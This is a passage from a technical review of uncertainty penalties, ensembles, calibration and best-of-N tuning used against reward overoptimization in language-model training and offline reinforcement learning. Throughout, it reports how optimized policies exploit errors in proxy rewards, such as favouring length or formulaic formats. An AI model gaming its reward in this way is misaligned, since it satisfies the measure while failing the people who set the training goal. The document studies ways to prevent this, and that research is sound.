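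This works only if the judges' errors are unrelated to each other and to the ensemble's. If both judges overrate long answers and the ensemble does not, the covariance includes their shared bias in the estimate of the ensemble's error. If the ensemble also overrates long answers, the subtraction cancels part of its real error, so the ensemble looks more accurate than it is. An exact answer check and a human judge are therefore a better pair than two similar language models.

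Good pairs of judges are hard to find for open-ended tasks. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families as possible judges. The models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Since their rankings tended to disagree on the open-ended prompts, the two models can't both be accurate measures of the same quality there.

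### Audits of real ensembles

Afrin and Shihab also measured shared error in real reward models. A panel of four models from three families had an effective size of only about 1.5. But they measured the errors against a single held-out reward model, and by their own argument its noise inflates the shared part, so the effective size may be somewhat larger.

When best-of-32 was used to choose responses from two small language models, the panel of four overstated the chosen response's quality by 0.80 and 0.69, compared with 1.19 and 1.27 for a single model. The chosen responses themselves improved less, with their shortfall from the best available response falling from 1.80 to 1.62 for one language model and from 1.72 to 1.45 for the other.

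A second audit avoided the noisy judge by checking answers to GSM8K problems exactly. Afrin and Shihab tested all 31 panels that can be formed from five reward models, using the same 32 responses per problem. All five together chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single models did on average, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8 points. Subtracting an uncertainty penalty added almost nothing. The plain mean chose a correct answer for 12 of the 120 test problems, and the penalized mean for 13. The language model that wrote the responses solved only 3% of the problems it tried, so the test could have missed a modest benefit.

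They also tried to calculate a guaranteed upper limit on the ensemble's error variance. With 80 pairs of responses, the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, while the typical variance estimate was 0.017, so the guarantee was useless. Shrinking the allowance to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs. The limit has to hold for any distribution of errors within a stated range, which is far more demanding than roughly estimating the scale.

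### Do wider error bars go with larger errors?

Pessimism penalizes some responses more than others, so the error bars must have the right width for individual responses as well as on average. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, showed how different these two properties can be. They built ensembles by fine-tuning copies of one pretrained language model on human comparisons of summaries. Each copy had a different random final layer and a different sample of the data.

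The ensemble's overall probabilities were well calibrated. When it gave a summary a 70% chance of being preferred, people preferred it about 70% of the time. But such a probability mixes two kinds of uncertainty. People may disagree about two similar summaries, which more training data would not change, or the model may not have learned enough to tell which one they would prefer. Pessimism requires an estimate of the second kind, which Gleave and Irving based on how much the ensemble's members disagreed.

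To test that estimate, they needed the true probabilities. They trained one model on all the human data, treated its predictions as the truth, and used it to label a smaller training set for the ensemble. They could then calculate the ensemble's error on every comparison. The rank correlation between this error and the disagreement among the ensemble's members was at most 0.36, though it rose modestly with more members and larger models. When they used disagreement to choose which comparisons to label next, the resulting reward model was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen comparisons.

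A correlation of 0.36 between the width of the error bars and the size of the errors is weak, but even perfect error bars would not reach 1, because an estimate with a wide error bar is sometimes close to the truth by luck. If the true widths typically vary by a factor of two in either direction and the errors are normally distributed, perfect error bars would reach only about 0.5.

Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they came from one pretrained model. Later results partly support this. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles whose members were pretrained separately held up better under optimization than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. In a three-run pilot, Afrin and Shihab chose training prompts by disagreement and could not tell whether this was better than choosing at random.

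More recent tests of error bars on ordinary responses are more encouraging. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, trained models to predict numerical ratings, then measured the average squared error on the half of the test responses with the lowest estimated uncertainty. The baseline was a plain model with no uncertainty estimate, scored on random halves.

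| Data set | Plain model, random half | Ensemble, most certain half | Pan and colleagues' method, most certain half |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer (helpfulness) | 0.611 | 0.433 | 0.387 |
| UltraFeedback (overall quality) | 1.481 | 0.473 | 0.383 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (severity of harm) | 0.173 | 0.110 | 0.013 |

Part of the improvement may come from better predictions, since each method also made its own estimates of the ratings. A cleaner test is to keep the predictions fixed, sort the measured responses by error bar, divide them into a few groups, and check whether groups with a larger average squared error bar also have a larger average squared error.

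Afrin and Shihab also recommend plotting disagreement against error and looking closely at responses with low disagreement and large errors, where shared errors show up. They suggest repeating the plot separately for short and long responses and for different tasks. Disagreement may simply track length, for example, and a length penalty would then have the same effect with less compute.

### Setting error bars from held-out errors

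Conformal calibration uses trusted measurements to set the width of the error bars, without assuming that errors follow a normal distribution. In a simple version, the engineer takes 99 measured responses not used in training, divides the absolute size of each error by its error bar, and sorts the 99 ratios. If the 90th smallest is 2.4, the 90% interval for a new response is its estimated reward plus or minus 2.4 error bars. Under a normal distribution the multiplier would be 1.64, so the original bars were too narrow by a factor of about 1.5.

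The interval has at least a 90% chance of containing the new response's true reward, however bad the original error bars were. If the new response comes from the same source as the 99 measured ones, its ratio is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among them all, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The exact condition is exchangeability, which means that reordering the 100 responses would not change their joint probability. Intervals of finite width need at least 9 measurements for a 90% guarantee and 19 for a 95% one.

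The 90% is an average over responses. If 5% of the reference policy's responses are unusual, the intervals could miss the true reward of every unusual response and still contain 90% of the true rewards overall. If optimization made nearly all responses unusual, almost every interval would be wrong. Multiplying all the error bars by one number also leaves their order unchanged, so this simple version can correct their scale but not their ranking.

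Pan and colleagues also try to get the width of each interval right. For each response, their reward model predicts several quantiles, values that the true rating should fall below with stated probabilities. Neighbouring quantiles are close together where the predicted probability is high. For each held-out response, they count how many adjacent gaps between quantiles the shortest interval must span to reach the actual rating. They then choose a count large enough for 90% of these responses and use it for new ones, so the interval is wider when the predicted quantiles are further apart.

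They prove the usual average guarantee, and also that the coverage becomes right for nearly every individual response as the data grow, but only if the predicted quantiles approach the true ones. That condition is much of what an engineer would want to check.

Converting an interval back into an error bar can introduce a new scale error. A 90% interval for a normal distribution is 3.29 standard deviations wide. Pan and colleagues' formula divides the full width by 1.64, which is the correct divisor for half the width, so for normal errors their error bars are twice as large as they should be. This mistake is easy to miss because the intervals themselves are still correct.

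### When the responses change

Conformal guarantees depend on the new responses resembling the measured ones, but optimization changes the responses. Even best-of-N, which does not change the policy, violates this condition because the responses it selects are more likely to be scored too high.

Afrin and Shihab bound how far the chosen response's score is likely to exceed its true quality. Suppose the errors of the ensemble's mean have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v. Then the chance that one response's error exceeds t is at most exp(−t²/2v), and the chance that any of K responses has an error above t is at most K times that, which is small when t is well above √(2v log K). A similar argument shows that, on average, the score of the highest-scoring of K responses exceeds its true quality by at most √(2v log K), leaving aside any offset shared by all responses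 to the prompt, and that this response falls short of the truly best one by at most twice that amount.

With v = 0.68, as in the ensemble of five, the limit on the overstatement is 1.4 for 4 responses and 2.7 for 256. The limit grows slowly with the number of responses, but it is several times what someone would expect from errors that average zero. In a small audit of real reward models, the largest error among 32 responses averaged about half the corresponding limit. The limit doesn't cover training that changes the policy in response to earlier scores, unless the errors still meet the same condition at every step.

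Policy training can change the errors much more than selection does. Eisenstein and colleagues studied this with 25 reward models for each task and model size, made from five pretraining runs with five fine-tuning runs each. On ordinary held-out data, the standard deviation in accuracy among models of the same size was at most 1.2 percentage points. The models disagreed much more after optimization, especially when the KL penalty was weak. Two reward models from different pretraining runs gave their highest scores to different responses in a set of 16 more than half the time.

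Ensemble members disagree more as the policy moves away from familiar text, which is useful for pessimism because it widens the error bars. Ensembles resisted overoptimization better than single reward models, but all members shared some errors. Summaries optimized for factual accuracy became too short, those optimized for general quality became too long, and the assistant overused formulaic answer formats.

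Adding more members to the ensemble would not have helped. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) later proved that when the members share a bias, the policy trained on the ensemble approaches the best policy for their average reward as the ensemble grows, and that average still contains the bias.

Careful calibration can also fail when the questions change. In *Pause and Reflect*, Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026) studied systems that answer a question only when enough of 16 sampled solutions agree, giving more weight to solutions that a reward model scores highly. They used a conformal method to set the required level of agreement so that the system would answer wrongly on at most 10% of all questions. They calibrated it on 200 GSM8K questions and tested it on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. The accuracies below are for the weighted vote when the system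 answers every question.

| Model | Accuracy on GSM8K | Accuracy on MATH | Wrong answers on MATH | Wrong answers after recalibrating on 25 MATH questions | Questions answered after recalibrating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 73% | 72% | 7.3% | 5.4% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 87% | 62% | 26.1% | 8.4% | 41% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 91% | 59% | 40.9% | 6.1% | 19% |

With a target of 5% wrong answers, the DeepSeek model reached 15% and Gemma reached 34%. After calibration on the harder set instead, Gemma declined every GSM8K question at the same target, although it could have answered 91% of them correctly.

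Just 25 labelled questions from the new set brought the error rate below 10% for all three models. This kind of control holds only on average, and when Gu and colleagues used 50 questions, the DeepSeek model's error rate was 11.6%, slightly over the target. The recalibrated systems also answered far fewer questions. New labels can correct a threshold but don't make the confidence scores more informative, and these scores did not separate right answers from wrong ones well enough for the systems to answer more.

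### Measurements during training

Few researchers have measured a reward's calibration on the responses a policy produces during training. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, did so for a judge built by their company, FuturixAI. The reward is the judge's estimate of the probability that a mathematics answer is correct. They calibrated the judge on 1,024 labelled answers from other language models, then left it unchanged while training Qwen3-1.7B for 100 steps. They could check all 25,600 responses from the run because the problems had known answers.

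Calibration error, the average gap between the stated probability and the share of answers that were correct, was 0.074 for the paper's judge. It was 0.141 for an ordinary language-model judge built on the same base model and used as the reward in a separate training run. The paper's judge was slightly too cautious throughout. Its average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the policy's true accuracy and showed no upward drift, so there was no sign of the policy exploiting it.

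The result was worse when they trained only on problems that the policy usually failed. The judge gave answers to these problems an average 28% chance of being correct, but only 17% were. It still ranked right answers above wrong ones fairly well, so most of the error came from probabilities that were too high overall. As with Gu and colleagues' systems, a calibration that worked on a mixture of problems gave overconfident probabilities on hard ones.

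Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest recalibrating on about 100 labelled answers to hard problems. They tested recalibration only on fixed sets of answers from other subjects, not during training. On programming problems, 100 new labels reduced the calibration error from 0.142 to 0.090. They suspect that some error remains because a judge that reads code without running it can't detect some of the mistakes.

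Training can also affect the policy's own confidence, which matters if the same model later serves as a judge. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, rewarded an 8-billion-parameter model for agreeing with wrong answers. Its calibration error on multiple-choice questions rose from 0.097 to 0.103, too small a change to distinguish from chance. Rescaling its probabilities on 200 held-out questions reduced the error by about 60%. The model had often resisted the wrong answers before training, so stronger pressure to agree might have harmed its calibration more.

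These runs were short, and the mathematics problems had answers that a program could check. In a long run on open-ended tasks, an engineer would have to pay for new trusted measurements as the policy changes. The most useful measurements are of responses from the latest policy, including those the proxy scores highest. It also helps to measure two responses to the same prompt and compare the predicted difference with the measured one, because this cancels any offset shared by all responses to that prompt. If the predicted advantage of the responses the proxy scores highest keeps growing while their measured advantage does not, the old error bars no longer describe the errors the policy is exploiting.

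## Choosing the penalty for language-model training

After testing an ensemble's error bars, an engineer still has to combine its scores for each response into a single reward and decide how much disagreement among the scores should lower it. The default penalty weight, λ = 1/(2β), needs no tuning, but with a typical KL coefficient β it is a hundred times larger than the weight used in the best-known experiment.

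### Three ways to combine the scores

Coste and colleagues compared three rules.

- The mean averages the members' scores. This cancels some individual errors but isn't pessimistic, since one member's large overestimate still raises the average.
- The minimum uses the lowest score. The reward is then too high only if every member overestimates the response.
- The penalized mean is the familiar μ − λσ², computed from the members' scores.

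The minimum becomes a stronger penalty as the ensemble grows, although Coste and colleagues count it as an advantage that the minimum has nothing to tune. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the lowest of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations below their true mean, the lowest of five 1.16 and the lowest of ten 1.54. The minimum of five members therefore behaves roughly like μ − κσ with κ = 1.2.

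The penalized mean penalizes small disagreements less than the minimum of five does, and large ones more. With λ = 0.5, a standard deviation of 0.2 lowers a response's score by 0.02 points under the penalized mean and by about 0.23 under the minimum. With a standard deviation of 4, the reductions are 8 and 4.7 points. They are equal at a standard deviation of about 2.3.

### One formula for all three rules

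Hahami and colleagues derive the three rules from a single formula. They describe what is known about a response's reward by a probability distribution p, then imagine an adversary who can replace p with a worse distribution Q. The adversary pays for the change, at a price of β times the KL divergence of Q from p, and so minimizes

(average reward under Q) + β × KL(Q from p).

The solution multiplies the probability of each possible reward r by exp(−r/β) and rescales, which shifts weight toward low rewards. Putting this back into the expression gives the effective reward, the number that training should use:

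−β log E[exp(−r/β)],

where E is the average under p.

If p is normal, the adversary lowers its mean by σ²/β. The KL divergence is then σ²/(2β²), so the KL term adds σ²/(2β), and the effective reward is μ − σ²/β + σ²/(2β) = μ − σ²/(2β). This is the penalized mean with λ = 1/(2β).

The other two rules are limiting cases. As β grows, the adversary changes the weights less, and the effective reward approaches the mean. As β approaches zero, the penalty for changing the weights vanishes, so the adversary puts all the weight on the lowest score and the effective reward approaches the minimum.

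For distributions that aren't normal, the penalized mean is an approximation. The next terms in the series depend on skewness and tail weight, and they grow faster than the variance term as β shrinks. The table applies both versions to the earlier ensemble with eight scores of 2 and two of −1.

| β | λ = 1/(2β) | Exact effective reward | Penalized mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
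| 1 | 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | 2 | −0.60 | −1.80 |
| 0.01 | 50 | −0.98 | −78.60 |

The exact value stays between the lowest score and the mean, while the approximation has no lower limit. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the approximation for small ensembles. With only a few scores, the exact formula is too high on average, and when β is small, a single low score determines nearly the whole result.

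### What the default assumes

The default λ = 1/(2β) requires calibrated variances. Hahami and colleagues point out that the usual training method for reward models works against calibration, because it gives a pair the same label whether 51% or 99% of people would order it that way. They suggest training on the annotators' degree of confidence instead. Tuning λ, rather than fixing it by formula, can also compensate for errors in the variance.

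The 71% relative error of a five-member variance estimate also matters more when λ is large. If the true variance is 0.1 and λ is 0.5, the penalty is 0.05, give or take 0.035, which hardly matters when good and bad responses differ by about a point. If λ is 50, the penalty is 5, give or take 3.5, and errors in the variance can outweigh real differences in quality.

The default also uses the coefficient β for two purposes. In training, β sets how far the policy may move from the reference, and in the derivation, it sets how wrong the reward might be. Hahami and colleagues use the same value for both for simplicity, but say the values can differ. If the adversary's coefficient in the derivation is cβ instead, the penalty becomes λ = 1/(2cβ), and the practitioner has to choose c.

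### Evidence that tuning may be unnecessary

Coste and colleagues tested the rules on a language model with 1.4 billion parameters. A reward model with 7 billion parameters served as the true reward and labelled the training comparisons. In most experiments, they flipped 25% of these labels to imitate disagreement between people. Each ensemble had five reward models that differed only in the random starting values of their final layer and the order of the training data. They optimized using either best-of-N, with N up to 12,500, or 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

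For best-of-N, they found that λ = 0.5 worked best but most reasonable values worked well, and they concluded that there is "potentially no need to tune this hyperparameter". Their win rates, shown in the table, may help explain why. Each is the percentage of an ensemble's final responses that beat those from single reward models when a quarter of the labels were wrong.

| Size of each reward model | Best-of-N, mean | Best-of-N, λ = 0.5 | Reinforcement learning, mean | Reinforcement learning, λ = 0.5 |
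|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million parameters | 57.7 | 61.3 | 50.8 | 59.0 |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 72.3 | 73.8 | 56.2 | 63.1 |

In best-of-N, averaging alone gave most of the improvement. At a third size, 44 million parameters, the mean won 57.8% of the time and the penalized mean 58.2%. If the whole penalty adds only a point or two, the value of λ can't matter much. In reinforcement learning, the penalty added seven or eight points, about twice the standard deviation across the single models.

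Even there, a small penalty may be enough. The variance among the members grew about 2.5-fold during the run when the policy trained on the mean, but only by about 20% with λ = 0.1. Once the policy stays among responses on which the members agree, there is little variance left for a larger λ to penalize.

The simulated true reward probably makes choosing the penalty look easier than it is. The flipped labels were random, so they didn't give the ensemble a consistent bias. Human annotators may consistently favour something like length, which would give the ensemble members a shared error. The same model also produced the labels and judged the results, so any bias it had counted as quality.

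The range of λ also matters. The two values that Coste and colleagues discuss individually, 0.1 and 0.5, differ by a factor of five. Tolerating a fivefold change in λ is equivalent to tolerating error bars that are wrong by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. That is useful, but the audits of real ensembles found that larger errors are possible, and results at 0.1 and 0.5 provide little evidence about penalties of 5 or 50.

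Engineers can't choose the penalty from how well the reward models fit held-out comparisons. In one set of five reward models, the one with the worst validation loss was not prone to overoptimization, while some with lower losses were.

### Setting λ and β together

In reinforcement learning, Coste and colleagues used λ = 0.5 for the penalized mean and got their best results with a KL coefficient β of 0.01. The default λ for that β is 50, a hundred times the value they used. In Hahami and colleagues' terms, λ = 0.5 corresponds to c = 100.

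Miscalibration is unlikely to explain a gap this large. If the five members' errors were independent, the error variance of their average would be a fifth of the variance among them, and the right default λ would fall from 50 to 10. Shared errors would call for a larger λ. The error bars would have to be ten times too wide to explain the whole gap. A simpler explanation is that a β of 0.01 was a convenient setting for training, not a measure of how wrong the reward might be. The comparison isn't exact, though, because Coste and colleagues report λ = 0.5 as the best value for best-of-N, which has no β.

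With the penalized mean as the reward, exponential reweighting gives each response the weight exp((μ − λσ²)/β). Changing λ can reverse which of two responses gains weight relative to the other, while changing β only makes that preference stronger or weaker.

Response A from earlier has a score of 1.2 and an error bar of 0.2, and response B has a score of 1.6 and an error bar of 1. With β = 1, training favours B by a factor of 1.5 if there is no penalty, and A by a factor of 1.08 if λ = 0.5. With β = 0.1, it favours B by a factor of 55 if there is no penalty, and A by a factor of 2.2 if λ = 0.5. The default for β = 0.1 is λ = 5, which favours A by a factor of about 10¹⁹ and in effect rules out B.

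The choice of λ therefore matters more when the KL penalty is loose. A tight penalty keeps the policy near the reference whatever the rule, and Hahami and colleagues expect the plain mean to do about as well as any other rule.

Pessimism and the KL penalty can also partly replace each other. With mislabelled data, the mean did best with β = 0.1, while the minimum and the penalized mean did best with β = 0.01. Without any KL penalty, the two pessimistic rules reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. With β = 0.01, they stayed stable when Coste and colleagues extended training to 10,000 steps.

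An engineer who changes β should therefore choose λ again. Five values, each about three times the last, cover the range from 0.5 to 50. If β is already high because the proxy is noisy overall, λ should account only for differences in reliability between responses. Otherwise, the same uncertainty is counted twice.

### Cheaper error bars

Five full reward models take up a lot of memory, so two studies from 2024 tested ways to estimate uncertainty with less. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) kept one pretrained model fixed and trained five small sets of additional weights, a technique called low-rank adaptation. The resulting reward models were too similar, so the team added a training term that made the sets of weights differ more.

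Without that term, disagreement rose quickly early in policy training and then no longer distinguished good responses from overoptimized ones. With it, disagreement rose gradually. On a summarization task with four random seeds, the policy trained on the ensemble's mean overoptimized badly, and subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation prevented this. The penalized policy had a lower proxy score but a higher true score, again measured by a larger reward model.

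Zhai and colleagues gave the KL penalty and the uncertainty penalty separate coefficients. They compared training with and without the uncertainty penalty but did not test several strengths, so their results support using pessimism without helping to choose λ. They also warn that the uncertainty penalty can penalize good responses too heavily when they are only slightly unfamiliar.

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, did without an ensemble. A reward model turns each response into a list of numbers, e, and its last layer combines them into a score. Their error bar is

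b√(eᵀM⁻¹e),

where M summarizes the lists from the training data. The error bar is small for responses that resemble the training data and grows for those that don't. The multiplier b plays the role of κ. In theory it follows from the desired confidence level, but they found the right level hard to know in advance and treated b² as a setting to tune.

They tried b² = 1, 5, 10 and 15, so b ranged from 1 to about 3.9. For each value, they recorded the average reward on validation prompts every 100 steps and monitored the average error bar. Among the values for which the error bar stopped growing late in training, they chose the one with the highest validation reward. That reward apparently came from the proxy itself, and choosing b by proxy reward tends to result in too little caution. The condition on the error bar has to prevent this, and it can do so only for errors that show up in the error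 bar.

Zhang and colleagues also penalize the policy as a whole, using the one set of last-layer weights within the confidence region that is worst for it. They prove that this is less pessimistic than subtracting an error bar from each response's reward. Subtracting error bars assumes the worst about each response separately, even if no single reward model could be that wrong about all of them at once.

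They compared the resulting policies on 200 dialogue prompts and 100 posts to summarize. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses in both orders, and three people voted when its two verdicts conflicted or it rated the pair a tie. Against ordinary reinforcement learning, the new method won 31% of the dialogue comparisons and lost 20%, with the rest tied. On summaries, it won 75% and lost 18%.

Much of the second gap came from another part of the method, which measures reward relative to good reference responses. Ordinary reinforcement learning with the same references lost by only 55% to 39%, a difference of less than two standard errors with 100 posts.

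Zhang and colleagues also point out that subtracting from the reward can shrink its overall scale, which slows learning much as a lower learning rate would. This can distort any comparison of penalties, since a strong one might seem to prevent overoptimization only because the policy has hardly trained. To avoid this, they rescaled the penalized rewards to their original size.

### Choosing N from measured scores

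Best-of-N needs no penalty if the engineer chooses the right N. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) presents HedgeTune, which finds this N from responses that have both a proxy score and a true score.

The method converts each proxy score to a percentile u between 0 and 1. The best of N random responses has a percentile with probability density Nu^(N−1), so if r(u) is the average true reward at percentile u, the average true reward of the chosen response is the integral of r(u) × Nu^(N−1). HedgeTune finds the N at which this stops rising, by solving

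∫ r(u) (1 + N log u) u^(N−1) du = 0.

The factor 1 + N log u is positive for percentiles above exp(−1/N) and negative below. Raising N therefore moves probability toward about the top 10% of responses when N is 10, and the top 1% when N is 100. Raising N further helps as long as the responses that gain probability are truly better than those that lose it.

In an example from the paper, true reward is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), where u is a response's percentile under the proxy. The reward is scaled so that its peak, at the 92nd percentile, equals 1. A random response averages 0.19. Choosing the response with the highest proxy score from N samples works best at N = 12 or 13, where true reward averages 0.68. The average is 0.50 at N = 4, 0.43 at N = 50 and 0.27 at N = 100.

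The curve has at most one peak or trough if r(u) itself rises and then falls at most once. Khalaf and colleagues state that this is true for any bounded true reward, which is too general. For example, if true reward is 1 between the 50th and 80th percentiles and in the top 0.1%, and 0 elsewhere, the average is 0.39 at N = 2, 0.03 at N = 25 and 0.63 at N = 1,000. An engineer can't be sure that r(u) meets the condition, so plotting the whole curve is safer than accepting the first solution.

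The method's main drawback is the amount of data it needs. Khalaf and colleagues tested it on the responses that Coste and colleagues had published, using 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each, or about 10 million true scores from a reward model. With 1,000 randomly chosen responses, only about ten would be in the top 1%, and those ten would largely determine whether to go beyond N = 100. Khalaf and colleagues suggest using a language-model judge or a more expensive reward model as the source of true scores. They also note that an ordinary search over settings can find a good value when only preference data are available.

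The same paper tunes a softer version of best-of-N, which draws n responses and picks one at random, with higher-scoring responses more likely to be picked. A sharpness parameter sets how strongly the choice favours high scores. Sharpness is best at the point where true reward and proxy percentile no longer have a positive covariance across responses weighted by their chance of being picked. In a test with 60,000 summaries of one post, Khalaf and colleagues reversed the proxy's ordering near the top. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5%, the tuned soft version achieved about 10% more true reward than plain best-of-N from about N = 50 onward.

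They also suggest drawing a random number of responses, one plus a Poisson-distributed count, and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. If the proxy scores are percentiles, the resulting KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the smallest that could achieve the same average proxy score. An engineer could use this method to preview the effect of different KL coefficients without training a policy for each. However, the preview only covers fairly small KL divergences, since even drawing 1,000 responses on average gives only about 5.9 nats.

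### Pessimism when choosing among samples

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different method, whose results don't get worse as N grows. The method depends on ε, the root-mean-square error of the proxy on the reference policy's responses, and on coverage, C, which measures how rare good responses are. If a good policy uses only responses that make up 1% of the reference policy's output, in the same relative proportions, C is 100.

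They prove that every method falls short of the good policy by at least ε√C/4 in some cases. They also prove that best-of-N eventually gets worse as N increases, and that even with the best N it can fail to achieve the best possible guarantee.

Their method, inference-time pessimism, replaces the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence, which grows much faster when a policy makes rare responses common. In one standard form, the policy maximizes its average proxy reward minus α/2 times its own coverage. Each response's probability is then its reference probability times a weight, which is (score − t)/α, or zero if the score is below the threshold t. This weight rises linearly with the score, whereas under a KL penalty it rises exponentially. With α = 1, a response that scores 10 points above the threshold has a weight of 10, while under a KL penalty with a coefficient of 1,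 10 extra points multiply the weight by about 22,000.

Huang and colleagues sample from this policy by rejection sampling, drawing responses and accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight. More samples bring the output closer to this fixed policy, so extra computation doesn't optimize the proxy any harder. On GSM8K with an older reward model, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as the number of samples grew, while that of the pessimistic method rose and levelled off.

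The remaining choice is α. For any policy with coverage C′, the proxy's average error is at most ε√C′. It follows that the pessimistic policy falls short of the good one by at most

ε√C + αC/2 + ε²/(2α).

This bound is smallest when α = ε/√C. The penalty should therefore be stronger when the proxy is less accurate and weaker when good responses are rarer. An α that is half or twice the best value raises the bound by only 12.5%, and one that is off by a factor of four raises it by 56%. Huang and colleagues report that their method's results were also robust to the strength of the penalty.

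An engineer can estimate ε from trusted measurements of ordinary reference responses, which are easier to collect than the extreme ones HedgeTune needs. But they have to guess C, because it describes a good policy that nobody has yet. Both quantities also differ between prompts.

### Does early caution lead to more reward hacking?

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, claim that more caution in one stage of training causes more damage in the next. They first trained a 14-billion-parameter model with different values of β by direct preference optimization, which fits a policy to human comparisons without a separate reward model. In this method too, a larger β holds the policy closer to a reference. They then trained each policy further against the average score of three reward models and measured its accuracy on GSM8K. The policies with β = 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38 had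 damage scores of 31, 43 and 146.

The experiment has one score for each of three settings. Three unrelated scores would come out in increasing order one time in six, so the ordering can't be significant at the 5% level, although the paper reports that it is. The second stage's KL coefficient was also proportional to β before a further adjustment, so it was nominally 7.7 times larger in the most cautious setting than in the least cautious one. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of early caution from that of later caution.

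The damage score is also hard to interpret. Sahoo and colleagues divide the proxy and true rewards by the size of their starting values, subtract the scaled true reward from the scaled proxy reward, and add up only the positive differences. Most differences were negative, meaning that the scaled true reward was higher, and they reached −3 million in the least cautious setting. A starting accuracy of zero would explain this, because the formula would then divide by about 0.0000001 and turn a later accuracy of 36% into 3 million. If so, the negative difference reflects an improvement in the policy, which the score leaves out.

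Their explanation is that a high β reduces the policy's entropy, or variety, and leaves it with fewer ways to improve other than exploiting the reward models. But the three policies had nearly the same entropy after the first stage, between 0.81 and 0.82, and the most cautious policy's entropy rose slightly in the second. The proof in the paper's appendix concludes that entropy rises with β, the opposite of the proposition it is meant to support. Disagreement among the reward models did increase with β, from 1.80 to 2.09, even though the more cautious policies' responses were closer to the reward models' training data.

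These three scores don't justify lowering β, though the idea is plausible. The two stages optimize different estimates of quality, and staying close to a reference in the first stage doesn't guarantee that the second stage's reward models are accurate near that reference. A fair test would keep the second-stage coefficient fixed, repeat each setting with several random seeds and report accuracy directly.

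## Choosing the penalty in offline reinforcement learning

Offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy only on logged data, uses the same kinds of penalty, and researchers have tested different penalty strengths on many more tasks there than in language-model training. Most of these tasks are simulations, where it is easy to run a finished policy and measure its true reward. Many of the published results depend on using those measurements to tune the penalty, which a hospital or bus company learning from its own records usually can't do.

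### Why rarely tried actions look too good

Many offline methods learn a value Q(s, a), an estimate of the total future reward after taking action a in state s. They multiply each reward by a discount γ, slightly below 1, for every step of delay. For each logged step with reward r and next state s′, training moves Q(s, a) toward

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over the actions a′ possible in the next state. The logs may contain few examples of some of these actions, so their values are partly guesses and the maximum suffers from the optimizer's curse. Here the inflation also builds up, because each inflated value enters the target for the step before.

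Suppose all rewards are zero, every state offers three actions that lead to the same next state, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the three errors averages 0.085. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, this overestimate accumulates over future steps to 0.085/(1 − 0.99), or about 8.5. An agent that could act would try the overrated action, see that it earned nothing and lower the estimate, but an agent with only logged data can't run that test, so the error stays.

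Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, prove that choosing the policy with the highest estimated value works well if at least one good policy is not badly underestimated and no policy is badly overestimated. The condition on overestimates is much harder to meet. Most tasks have far more bad policies than good ones, and the logs contain little information about most of the bad ones, so at least one of them will probably have a very high estimate.

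### Where the strength setting enters

Model-based methods learn a simulator from the logs and train the policy inside it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual penalized reward as r(s, a) − λu(s, a), where u is the simulator's uncertainty. *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) includes an implementation in which u is the standard deviation of an ensemble's predictions of how the state will change. λ therefore converts disagreement about a quantity such as the angle of a robot's knee into units of reward, and its right value depends on the scales of both the disagreement and the reward.

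Other methods lower the value estimates. *Incorporating Explicit Uncertainty Estimates into Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a version that subtracts αu(s, a) from each training target. These penalties accumulate just as the errors do, so a penalty of 0.1 at every step lowers a value by 10 when γ = 0.99.

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers values without an explicit uncertainty estimate. The same paper shows that its implied uncertainty is the policy's probability of an action divided by the logged probability, minus 1. If the policy takes an action 60% of the time and the logs contain it 10% of the time, the penalty is 5α. The penalty depends on how unusual the action is, whether or not its value estimate is wrong.

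Many methods train several Q-functions and use the lowest value. As with the minimum rule for reward models, a larger ensemble gives a stronger penalty, so the number of Q-functions controls how pessimistic the method is. With 50 Q-functions and independent normal errors, the lowest value is on average 2.25 standard deviations below the mean.

A third family of methods penalizes the policy for departing from the logged behaviour, much as a KL penalty does for language models. The penalty's strength is the weight on imitation relative to estimated value. Its scale can be unintuitive. In the version that Buckman and colleagues analyse, the strength α can range from 0 to 1, but any α of at least 1 − γ gives pure imitation, so with γ = 0.99 the threshold is only 0.01. The penalty also doesn't shrink as the logs grow, so even unlimited data may not lead to the best policy.

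*Fighting Uncertainty with Gradients* (2023) describes the two extremes of penalty strength for a planner that uses a learned model. With no penalty, the planner can exploit the model's errors. With an infinite penalty, the planner ignores the reward and only stays near the data, which amounts to imitation if an expert produced the data.

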